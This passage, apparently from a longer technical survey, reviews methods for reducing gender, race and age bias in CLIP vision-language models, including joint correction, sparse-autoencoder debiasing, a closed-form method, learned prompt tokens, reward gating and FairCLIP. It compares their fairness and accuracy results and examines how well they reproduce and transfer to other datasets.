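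Fair PCA lowers zero-shot accuracy only slightly, partly because it removes only linear correlation with the attribute. FairSplit showed that a neural network can often recover gender when a linear probe no longer can.

A single benchmark can give a misleading picture of how debiasing affects general accuracy. When Ali and colleagues removed the 112 embedding dimensions most informative about race, accuracy on VOC, a dataset of images of everyday objects, rose from 85.7% to 87.9%, but ImageNet accuracy fell by more than five percentage points.

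### Correcting images and texts together

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli attribute much of the accuracy loss to a mismatch between image and text embeddings. Most earlier methods debias only one of the two. CLIP-clip debiases both but drops the same dimensions from each, which makes sense only if both encoders encode the same bias in the same dimensions.

To check, they ran association tests for six kinds of bias. The image embeddings linked men with careers and women with family. In the text embeddings, the clearest biases concerned race and the link between gender and science. Under the paper's sign convention, the science result ran against the stereotype, linking women with science and men with the liberal arts. The individual biases are uncertain because such tests are unstable for CLIP and they counted any result with p below 0.1 as significant. But the argument only requires the two encoders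 to differ, and Ghate and colleagues also found such differences across 131 models.

The proposed method trains one small network, B, which works on the output of both frozen encoders. B estimates the part of an embedding that carries the bias, and the method subtracts it:

u* = u − B(u) for images, v* = v − B(v) for texts

Training combines two losses:

- The **alignment loss** compares what B removes from an image with what it removes from the matching text. Forcing the two removed parts to be identical could erase details such as the background. Instead, the program measures how similar the removed image part is to many recent images, and how similar the removed text part is to many recent texts. It turns each list of similarities into probabilities and penalises the KL divergence between them.
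- The **counterfactual loss** swaps the gender in a text, for example "a photo of a female person" for "a photo of a male person". Half the time, the corrected version of the swapped text has to reproduce the original text's similarities to images. B can best meet this demand by making the two corrected texts nearly the same. A second term asks the corrected images to keep their original similarities to texts.

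Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli also propose a score that combines accuracy and fairness, called ABLE (Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation):

ABLE = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/exp(−MaxSkew))

ABLE is the harmonic mean of zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and exp(−MaxSkew), which is 1 when search results are perfectly even. ABLE is therefore low if either value is low.

The experiments measure general zero-shot accuracy with the correction always on, using ImageNet and 1,000 captioned photographs from Flickr. The Flickr score is how often the right match is among the top five results. The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/16, with gender as the protected attribute and FairFace as the source dataset. "Biased-prompts" is the method from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, which projects gender out of the text embeddings only.

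| | MaxSkew, FairFace | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr, finding the text | Flickr, finding the image | ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 68.3% | 96.4% | 85.5% | 73.9% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 68.0% | 95.4% | 83.0% | 77.6% |
| Biased-prompts | 0.161 | 65.1% | 94.3% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Joint correction | 0.080 | 68.1% | 96.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |

The joint correction reduced skew the most and lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.3 points. In text-to-image retrieval, the success rate fell by 1.2 points after debiasing for gender, 1.5 for age and 1.7 for race. These results, from the paper's tables, contradict its statement that all losses stayed below one point.

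On this encoder, CLIP-clip lost only slightly more ImageNet accuracy than the joint method, although it lost more than eight points in Ali and colleagues' test. The number of dropped dimensions probably explains the difference. The joint method's advantage is clearer with ViT-B/32, where it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 62.5%, while CLIP-clip lowered it to 59.6% and Biased-prompts to 60.4%. For age with ViT-L/14, however, Biased-prompts had slightly lower skew and a slightly higher ABLE than the joint method.

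ABLE combines accuracy and MaxSkew into one score, so it can hide a large loss of accuracy. With a MaxSkew of 0.080, the joint correction could have lost 6.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet and still matched the original CLIP's ABLE. A user who classifies photographs of products would get less accurate results without benefiting from the lower skew. Reporting accuracy and MaxSkew separately is safer.

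The experiments also give only modest support to the idea that mismatch causes the drop in accuracy. Removing the alignment loss lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.1% to 67.8% and the success rate for finding images from 84.3% to 83.4%. The effect may be small because the counterfactual loss also trains the network to preserve similarities.

Biased-prompts lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points because Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli applied it to every class text. Hirota and colleagues left the method out of their ImageNet test, arguing that it doesn't apply to texts such as "a photo of a car". A user who agrees can avoid the loss by keeping the original texts for such classes. In Hirota and colleagues' test, SANER lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 65.2%, and the learned prompt tokens of Berg and colleagues lowered it to 64.1%.

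These three studies report different ImageNet accuracies for the same original ViT-B/16 encoder (63.8%, 65.4% and 68.3%), probably because they worded the class texts differently. The 4.5-point gap between the lowest and the highest is larger than most of the accuracy losses they measure, so a method's accuracy should be compared only with that of the original CLIP in the same study.

### Stronger correction, higher cost

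An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, measured the effects of strengthening a correction. Their method, DebiasLens, attaches a sparse autoencoder to the encoder's last layer. The autoencoder encodes the layer's output as a much larger set of numbers, called neurons, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the output from them. An and colleagues trained one autoencoder for images on FairFace and one for texts on image captions, both without group labels. They then used group labels to find neurons that respond to nearly everyone in one group but not to the other groups, and set these neurons to zero. They blended the reconstruction with the original output, as CLIP-Adapter does, with α as the reconstruction's share.

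The results below are for CLIP ViT-B/16 with gender as the protected attribute. An and colleagues corrected either the image encoder or the text encoder:

| α | Images corrected: Imagenette accuracy / MaxSkew@1000 | Texts corrected: Imagenette accuracy / MaxSkew@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% / 0.188 | 99.1% / 0.167 |
| 0.4 | 99.0% / 0.162 | 99.1% / 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% / 0.142 | 98.5% / 0.071 |
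| 0.8 | 88.6% / 0.117 | 96.3% / 0.092 |
| 1.0 | 59.1% / 0.106 | 87.8% / 0.132 |

The two columns should start from the same values, since α = 0 leaves CLIP unchanged, so only the changes within each column are meaningful.

The accuracy figures come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. An embedding can shift a long way before CLIP confuses ten very different objects. The same shift would probably reduce accuracy more on the full ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include dozens of dog breeds. Even on Imagenette, the strength that An and colleagues chose for their main experiments, α = 0.6, raised the error rate on corrected images fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%.

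Increasing the strength of the image correction from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered MaxSkew by only another 0.036, while accuracy fell by 38 points. Correcting texts more strongly than 0.6 made both accuracy and skew worse.

Much of the effect on images may have little to do with gender. At α = 1.0, MaxSkew for gender was 0.105 when An and colleagues switched off the gender neurons and 0.106 when they switched off random ones. Passing the embedding through an autoencoder trained on faces therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction. An and colleagues warn that the reconstruction may drift towards the training images, which would explain why accuracy falls on photographs of objects. A general loss of information may therefore have lowered both skew and accuracy. The choice of neurons did matter for age, where MaxSkew was 0.727 with the chosen neurons switched off and 0.901 with random ones switched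 off.

### A guarantee about cosine similarity

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, calculate the strength of the correction with a formula instead of tuning it. The method needs no training and no images:

1. A language model (GPT-5) rewrites a text such as "a photo of a doctor" for each group, in several wordings. The average embedding of "a photo of a male doctor" and its variants becomes the prototype for men.
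2. The differences between the prototypes define the attribute directions. Both prototypes contain "doctor", so it largely cancels out and the correction spares it. Some earlier methods, including Biased-prompts, project out the prototypes themselves and so lose part of "doctor" too.
3. The method splits each embedding into a part along the attribute directions, with length s, and the rest, with length c. It shrinks the first part to a length r and rescales the rest so that the whole embedding u* again has length one.

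The cosine between the corrected and the original embedding is then

cos(u*, u) = r · s + √(1 − r²) · c

Lian and colleagues choose r so that the remaining share of the attribute equals the share of the worst possible damage:

r / s = (1 − cos(u*, u)) / (1 − c)

Full removal would cause the worst damage, 1 − c. If s is 0.6 and c is 0.8, r is 0.24. The corrected embedding then has a cosine of 0.92 with the original, compared with 0.80 after full removal, and keeps 40% of the gender component. The formula always leaves at least 38%, so a linear probe could still recover gender from the embedding, as in the earlier example where an adapter shrank the gender component to a tenth.

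The guarantee limits how much the correction can change the similarity between an image and a text:

|cos(u*, v*) − cos(u, v)| ≤ √(2(1 − cos(u*, u))) + √(2(1 − cos(v*, v)))

The inequality assumes that all embeddings have length one, and it holds for every image and text on any task. It also applies to any other correction that moves the embeddings equally far. This method contributes a smaller right-hand side than full removal would give.

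The limit is too loose to protect individual predictions. If the gender component is small in both the image and the text (s = 0.1), the formula moves both embeddings very little, but the limit still allows their cosine to change by 0.12. At CLIP's lowest temperature, 0.01, a change of that size multiplies the odds between two classes by e¹², or about 160,000. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the geometry of the embeddings, not measures such as F1 or recall.

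These experiments measured F1 separately, on images of people, so they test same-task accuracy. The tasks were blond hair in CelebA, with groups defined by gender and age together, and 18 occupations in FACET, with groups defined by gender. The gap is the largest difference between groups in the true-positive rate, averaged over the classes. On CelebA, this equals the averaged equalized odds difference, because the true-positive rate for "not blond" is one minus the false-positive rate for "blond". On FACET, the gap leaves out false positives. RoboShot and PRISM are other methods that need no attribute labels.

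| F1 / gap in points | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | FACET, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | FACET, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.0 / 25.1 | 70.8 / 8.9 | 60.7 / 15.3 | 59.2 / 9.3 |
| Closed-form method | 56.5 / 23.6 | 70.7 / 8.3 | 58.5 / 11.5 | 58.6 / 8.5 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 / 23.3 | 69.3 / 8.5 | 55.8 / 10.9 | 50.7 / 9.0 |
| PRISM | 52.9 / 23.9 | 69.0 / 8.1 | 56.3 / 14.7 | 50.5 / 8.4 |
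| FairerCLIP | 53.1 / 24.0 | 69.8 / 9.2 | 56.6 / 14.2 | 50.7 / 8.9 |
| Biased-prompts, full projection | 49.3 / 26.0 | 68.6 / 9.0 | 56.4 / 14.6 | 47.8 / 8.8 |

The closed-form method has the highest F1 of the corrected versions in every column, though it loses 2.2 points on CelebA with ResNet-50. Its gaps are close to the best but never the smallest. Its F1 advantage is largest on FACET with ResNet-50, where it loses 0.6 points and the other methods lose at least eight.

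However, all these methods improve fairness only slightly, and accuracy is easier to preserve when a correction changes little. On FACET with ViT-L/14, the closed-form correction narrowed the gender gap from 49.8 points to 47.5 in the occupation where it was widest.

In image search with ViT-L/14, the method lowered MaxSkew@1000 for gender on Flickr30K from 0.203 to 0.118. The right image appeared in the top five for 90.4% of searches, down only slightly from 91.0%. On COCO, another set of captioned photographs, that share fell from 83.8% to 81.1%. Lian and colleagues had replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions with "person", so none of these searches depended on gender.

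A test with Stable Diffusion used five prompts that specify a gender and that the original model handled poorly, such as "a photo of a female photographer". The original model produced the requested gender in 75.4% of the pictures, the closed-form method in 74.6%, and full projection in only 53.4%. Much of the gap between the two methods is probably due to the gender component that the closed-form method leaves in the embedding.

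## Whether the gains carry over to other datasets

A correction that costs little accuracy is still of little use if it works only on the dataset that supplied its training images. DeAR, for example, reduced skew by 26–71% on FairFace, its source dataset, but by only 7–25% on PATA. Four kinds of test show how far a gain carries over:

- **A new dataset of the same kind.** Researchers train on one set of cropped faces, such as FairFace, and test on another, such as UTKFace.
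- **A new kind of image.** They train on cropped faces and test on photographs of people in their surroundings, such as those in FACET.
- **A new attribute.** They train to reduce gender bias and then measure racial bias.
- **A repeat.** They run the same training again with a new random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training images. If repeats differ from each other more than the methods do, an apparent gain may be luck.

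### Learned prompts on two sets of faces

Berg and colleagues ran tests of transfer in 2022 with CLIP ViT-B/16. Their method keeps both encoders frozen and learns two tokens, lists of numbers that the text encoder reads as if they were extra words at the start of a query. Training goes like this:

1. The text encoder embeds ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person", with the two tokens in front.
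2. CLIP compares each face with all ten queries, which gives ten similarity scores.
3. A small network, the adversary, tries to predict the person's gender from these ten scores.
4. The adversary learns to predict better, while the tokens change so as to make it fail.

The tokens could win by making every score the same, which would also make CLIP useless. Berg and colleagues therefore added CLIP's original matching loss on captioned photographs from Flickr:

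loss for the tokens = λ · matching loss − adversary's cross-entropy

With the matching loss, gender MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace fell by 52%, and CLIP found Flickr images slightly more often than before. Without it, MaxSkew fell by 69%, but the success rate for finding Flickr images dropped from 85.9% to 64.2%. The transfer tests also start from a 69% reduction, so they apparently used the version without the matching loss.

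| | MaxSkew@1000, FairFace | MaxSkew@1000, UTKFace | NDKL, FairFace | NDKL, UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, gender | 0.233 | 0.034 | 0.103 | 0.014 |
| Tokens trained on FairFace | −69% | −37% | −73% | +17% |
| Tokens trained on UTKFace | −8% | −35% | +4% | −3% |

The UTKFace columns show little about transfer because there was hardly any bias to remove. Ranking an evenly mixed set at random gives an average MaxSkew of about 0.025 in the top 1,000. The original MaxSkew was 0.034, and both sets of tokens lowered it to about 0.022. The 17% rise in NDKL is also tiny in absolute terms, from 0.014 to 0.016.

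The result in the other direction is more informative because FairFace had plenty of bias to remove. Tokens trained on UTKFace left a MaxSkew of 0.21 on FairFace. Berg and colleagues point out that their FairFace training set was about four times as large as UTKFace, which may partly explain the remaining skew. The tokens may also have had little to learn from UTKFace, since these queries produced almost even results on it.

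Tokens trained to hide gender also lowered racial MaxSkew on FairFace by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.33, and racial NDKL by 45%. Berg and colleagues find this encouraging because more face datasets have gender labels than race labels. But the tokens may just have made the queries less precise. A version of CLIP that finds a quarter fewer of the right Flickr images ranks images more randomly, and a more random ranking has less skew for every attribute.

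The gains also depend on the words in the query. Berg and colleagues tested their tokens with 23 adjectives that they had not used in training, such as "honest" and "lazy". An and colleagues retested the method on FairFace with occupations and activities. Gender MaxSkew@1000 for CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 0.219 to 0.119 for adjectives, but only from 0.335 to 0.298 for occupations and from 0.198 to 0.193 for activities. Tests with adjectives alone would therefore suggest a far larger improvement than the tokens achieve in searches for occupations, such as "a photo of a doctor".

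### A new correction for every search

In July 2026, Han and colleagues published a method that learns no lasting correction at all. It adjusts CLIP for one query at a time and restores the original weights before the next. For an image search, it works as follows:

1. CLIP finds the image y* that best matches the query q.
2. A gate decides whether the query needs debiasing. It compares the query's similarity to y* with the average similarity between y* and texts such as "a photo of a male person". If the query's lead is below 0.02, the match may depend on demographics, and the gate opens.
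3. With the gate open, the method takes the 1,024 best matches as candidates and gives each one a reward. With the gate closed, it takes only ten.
4. It changes the text encoder in a few steps so that candidates with high rewards rank higher. The image encoder stays frozen.

The reward for candidate k is

reward = (sₖ − s̄) − δ · λ · dₖ

dₖ = Σ_c αₖ(c) · (p(c) − 1/C)

Here sₖ is the candidate's similarity to the query according to a separate CLIP ViT-L/14, and s̄ is the average over all candidates. δ is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed, and λ sets the debiasing strength. αₖ(c) measures how strongly the candidate resembles group c, p(c) is the average of αₖ(c) over all candidates, and C is the number of groups. If 60% of the candidates are clearly men and 40% clearly women, dₖ is 0.1 for each man and −0.1 for each woman, so the women move up.

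The method compares each candidate's embedding with the groups' average embeddings in a labelled source dataset to estimate which group the candidate resembles. Only these averages carry over from one dataset to another. The candidates come from the collection that the user is searching, and MaxSkew@1000 covers the top 1,000 results, nearly as many as the method's 1,024 candidates. The method therefore evens out almost exactly what the test measures, on the test images themselves, which DeAR and the learned tokens cannot do.

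Han and colleagues also retested three earlier methods. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 with UTKFace as the source dataset:

| MaxSkew@1000 | Gender: UTKFace | Gender: FairFace | Gender: FACET | Age: UTKFace | Age: FairFace | Age: FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 | 0.421 | 0.657 | 0.744 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.459 | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.745 |
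| Biased-prompts | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.777 | 0.635 |
| Joint correction | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.456 | 0.414 | 0.606 | 0.746 |
| Reward gating | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.151 | 0.641 | 0.742 |

For gender, the gains carry over well between the two face datasets. Reward gating lowered MaxSkew by 55% on UTKFace and 63% on FairFace, and the joint correction did nearly as well. So the poor transfer from UTKFace to FairFace that Berg and colleagues found does not always occur. The original CLIP's MaxSkew on UTKFace is higher here than in their test of the same encoder and attribute (0.114 against 0.034), probably because the queries differ.

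For age, reward gating worked well only on the source dataset, UTKFace, where MaxSkew fell by 64%. MaxSkew fell by 2% on FairFace and hardly changed on FACET. Even on UTKFace, the top 1,000 results became more even as a set, but the order within them stayed uneven, with NDKL falling only from 0.229 to 0.226.

Other combinations gave better results for age. With the smaller ViT-B/32, MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 0.617 to 0.385. With FairFace as the source dataset and ViT-B/16, it fell from 0.657 to 0.526 on FairFace and from 0.421 to 0.245 on UTKFace. (The paper gives the same UTKFace figures for ViT-B/32, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error.) On FACET, age skew stayed at about 0.74 with either encoder and either source dataset.

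CLIP-clip shows that a correction can also increase bias on a new dataset. On ViT-B/32, with UTKFace as the source dataset, it raised gender MaxSkew from 0.066 to 0.098 on UTKFace and from 0.138 to 0.253 on FairFace. With FairFace as the source, it lowered gender MaxSkew on both datasets.

Reward gating raised ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/16 from 68.3% to 70.4%, but most of that gain came from using the larger ViT-L/14 to supply the rewards. When Han and colleagues used ViT-B/16 for the rewards too, accuracy was 68.7%. For ViT-B/32, rewards from the larger model raised accuracy from 63.4% to 69.8%, while rewards from a model of the same size raised it only to 64.2%. The reduction in gender skew on UTKFace was about the same either way. On ImageNet, the method adjusts the image encoder instead of the text encoder, so someone who has only stored embeddings can't use it.

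The gate protects accuracy on unrelated tasks. It opened for 99.8% of the FACET queries and 0.1% of the ImageNet queries. Without it, ImageNet accuracy fell to 54.0%. The gate also opens for queries that specify a gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor", but the similarity part of the reward limits the damage. On FACET, the share of the top ten results with the requested gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

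The method also slows searches when its gate is open, from 4.5 milliseconds with the original CLIP to 467 on Han and colleagues' hardware. It reduced bias less when it corrected two attributes together than when it corrected one alone. On UTKFace with ViT-B/16, joint correction lowered gender MaxSkew to 0.072, compared with 0.051 for gender alone, and lowered race MaxSkew from 0.575 to 0.381, compared with 0.150 for race alone.

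### FairCLIP and the spread between repeats

Most of these figures come without any measure of how much they would change if someone ran the training again. The clearest evidence on this point concerns FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues proposed in 2024 for medical images. FairCLIP retrains the encoders instead of freezing them. Its source dataset holds 10,000 eye scans with clinical notes, and the task is to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Training adds a penalty to CLIP's usual loss:

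loss = CLIP loss + λ · Σ_g d(all patients, group g)

Each patient has a score for how similar their scan and note are. The Sinkhorn distance d measures roughly how far the scores of group g would have to move to match the distribution of scores across all patients.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated each experiment three times. They found that the published code computed similarity scores differently than the FairCLIP paper describes. It also selected the best version of the model on the test set, which inflates the results. They selected models on separate validation images instead, and tested both the published code and a version that follows the paper's description.

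Luo and colleagues had made two main claims. One was that CLIP is biased in favour of Asian, male, non-Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients, and that fine-tuning on the eye scans reduces this. Linear probes on the frozen ViT-L/14 encoder confirmed the biases:

| Attribute | Group: AUROC |
|---|---|
| Race | Asian 80.1%, White 76.9%, Black 73.4% |
| Gender | Men 80.1%, women 73.5% |
| Ethnicity | Non-Hispanic 76.7%, Hispanic 69.3% |
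| Language | Spanish 81.8%, English 76.4%, other 75.4% |

The evidence that fine-tuning helps is weaker. Average AUROC rose from 76.5% to 79.0%, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.9 points. AUROC for speakers of other languages fell to 67.2%. When the encoder stayed frozen, retraining the probe changed average AUROC by only 0.04 points. Nearly all of the spread therefore came from retraining the encoder, which suggests that probes trained on fixed embeddings give much steadier results across runs.

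The other claim, that FairCLIP makes zero-shot glaucoma detection both fairer and more accurate, didn't hold. Using the published code with CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 70.1% ± 1.6 (standard deviation over three runs).

| Attribute | Parity difference, ordinary fine-tuning | Parity difference, FairCLIP | AUROC, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.8 ± 5.7 points | 11.8 ± 6.8 | 66.3% ± 1.6 |
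| Gender | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 65.7% ± 2.0 |
| Ethnicity | 11.4 ± 4.9 | 5.5 ± 5.5 | 65.3% ± 4.2 |
| Language | 7.4 ± 6.1 | 5.3 ± 5.0 | 64.2% ± 1.6 |

FairCLIP had a smaller parity difference for ethnicity and language and a larger one for race and gender, but most of these changes are no bigger than the spread between runs, so a single run could be misleading. Ethnicity and language also have the smallest groups. Of the patients, 4.2% are Hispanic and 2.7% prefer a language other than English, which would be about 84 and 54 people in a test set of 2,000.

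The penalty made the groups' scores more alike, as its designers intended. For Black patients, the Sinkhorn distance fell from about 12,000 after ordinary fine-tuning to 31. But the diagnoses did not become reliably fairer. The version trained on language even had a smaller parity difference for race (6.8 ± 9.9) than the version trained on race.

Bakker and colleagues also tested FairCLIP on FairFace, using CLIP ResNet-50 to predict gender. The parity difference between race groups went from 22.7 ± 0.5 points to 22.4 ± 0.9, so FairCLIP had no clear effect there either.

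Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report better results for FairCLIP on chest X-rays in *AdFair-CLIP*. When they trained it on one hospital collection, CheXpert Plus, it improved on ordinary CLIP in zero-shot tests by an average of 34% across five measures of racial fairness. The average improvement was only 14% when they trained the encoder on a different collection, MIMIC-CXR, froze it and added a linear classifier trained on CheXpert Plus.

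That comparison changes both the classifier and the encoder's training data. Their tables also include a linear classifier on an encoder trained on CheXpert Plus, for which the same calculation gives 27%. The change of dataset therefore accounts for a drop from 27% to 14%. Gender showed no such drop (16% and 20%). All these figures come from 450 test images. If each of the three race groups has 150 images, chance alone can shift the difference between two groups' rates by several points. That is more than FairCLIP's whole improvement in parity difference for race in the zero-shot test, from 4.8 points to 3.2.

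Yi and colleagues also tested Berg's learned tokens on these X-rays. In the zero-shot setting, the tokens improved fairness by 37% for race and 40% for gender. The team didn't test the tokens with a linear classifier, which doesn't use the text embeddings that the tokens change.

### When a few labelled examples make things worse

Someone who doubts that a published adapter will work on their own photographs could label a few and train a new one. Zheng (2026) tested a realistic version of this in *SPOT*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. A user searches a photo album with CLIP ViT-L/14 and corrects some of its mistakes, and each method learns from the corrections. The table shows worst-group accuracy after 256 corrections, averaged over 20 trials, on two tasks: choosing among four hair colours and choosing among four race labels.

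| | CelebA, hair colour | FairFace, race | UTKFace, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 41.2% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 47.2% ± 9.6 | 44.2% ± 5.1 | 25.0% ± 10.2 |
| Tip-Adapter | 12.0% ± 5.2 | 20.4% ± 9.9 | 1.9% ± 1.8 |
| LP++ | 45.7% ± 12.8 | 43.7% ± 4.5 | 26.0% ± 11.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 41.3% ± 14.1 | 40.0% ± 11.6 | 47.5% ± 10.0 |
| SPOT | 67.9% ± 3.5 | 52.7% ± 4.8 | 56.6% ± 3.5 |

Tip-Adapter stores the labelled examples and compares new images with them, while LP++ trains the class weights directly. CLIP-Adapter helped on two datasets but fell below zero-shot accuracy on UTKFace. The standard deviation is about ten points on CelebA and UTKFace, so the result for any one user depends heavily on which mistakes they corrected.

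Zheng attributes the failures to overfitting. The corrections come only from images that CLIP got wrong, so they don't represent the album. If CLIP confuses some black-haired and brown-haired people, the correct label in every corrected example is the opposite of CLIP's answer, and an adapter with many weights can learn to reverse answers that were already correct.

SPOT leaves fewer choices to the corrections. It measures how strongly the embeddings of unlabelled photographs vary in each direction, and multiplies the part of each class text along a direction with variance e by

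G(e) = exp(−(ln e − m)² / (2σ²))

This keeps the directions whose variance is near a chosen level and shrinks the rest. The corrections set only m, σ and a small bonus for each class. Even so, with 32 corrections SPOT fell below zero-shot accuracy on FairFace (27.7%) and UTKFace (30.3%). Zheng designed both the test and the method that scored best on it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

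The thesis also retested PPA on blond hair in CelebA. PPA's worst-group accuracy was 77.8% with ViT-L/14 and 78.3% with ResNet-50, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reported 90.4% and 91.1%. Differences in the data used to train or choose settings may explain the gap, but the gap is as large as many published gains.

### Why corrections transfer poorly

The dataset's mix of men and women explains much of the apparent failure on FACET for gender. Han and colleagues measure skew against an even mix, and because most people in FACET are men, even a search that ignored gender would score about 0.42. The three earlier methods scored 0.456 to 0.460, so little bias remains beyond the dataset's imbalance. Reward gating scored 0.053 because it promotes women until they fill nearly half of the results.

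Cropped faces are a more likely reason for the failure on age. Han and colleagues suggest that gender shows in hair and clothing as well as in the face, while age depends on fine facial details that are lost when a person is far away or partly hidden. This fits their results, in which the same procedure, with group averages from cropped faces, worked on FACET for gender but not for age. The gate opened for nearly every FACET query, so it can't explain the failure. A direct test would compare close-up and distant people within FACET.

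Label definitions differ most for race. FairFace has separate labels for Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom UTKFace puts under "Others", and it divides East Asian from Southeast Asian people, so a correction for FairFace's seven groups doesn't correspond exactly to one for UTKFace's five. FACET has no race labels at all. Han and colleagues report race results only on the source dataset. Gender labels match more easily, partly because researchers exclude some people. Lian and colleagues, for example, leave out everyone in FACET whose gender annotators labelled non-binary or were unsure about.

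The subject of the photographs also matters. Ramos and colleagues sorted the images of one dataset into groups with similar content and ranked 29 CLIP models by gender bias in each group. The ranking over the whole dataset correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on watermarked photographs, but at −0.01 with the ranking on sports and −0.12 with the ranking on guitars. Some groups may have had little more than 100 images, so part of the disagreement is probably noise. Still, if bias varies this much within a dataset, a correction fitted to portraits may miss the bias in pictures of athletes.

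A correction can overfit to the attribute classifier used in training, so its gains can shrink even when the images stay the same. DeAR is trained against one frozen classifier, and Berg's tokens are trained against an adversary whose only input is ten similarity scores. An and colleagues retested the tokens on the same FairFace images and gender labels with different queries, and most of the gain disappeared for occupations and activities. Because the images and labels were unchanged, cropping, labeling and the mix of groups can't explain the loss. The tokens had apparently learned to hide gender in the scores for certain adjectives rather than in how CLIP represents people generally.

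No one has tested this explanation against the others for DeAR. Running both the original FairFace classifier and a newly trained one on the corrected PATA embeddings would distinguish the explanations. If only the new classifier predicts gender well, the correction has overfitted to the original one. If both classifiers do, the correction has failed to carry over to the new images.
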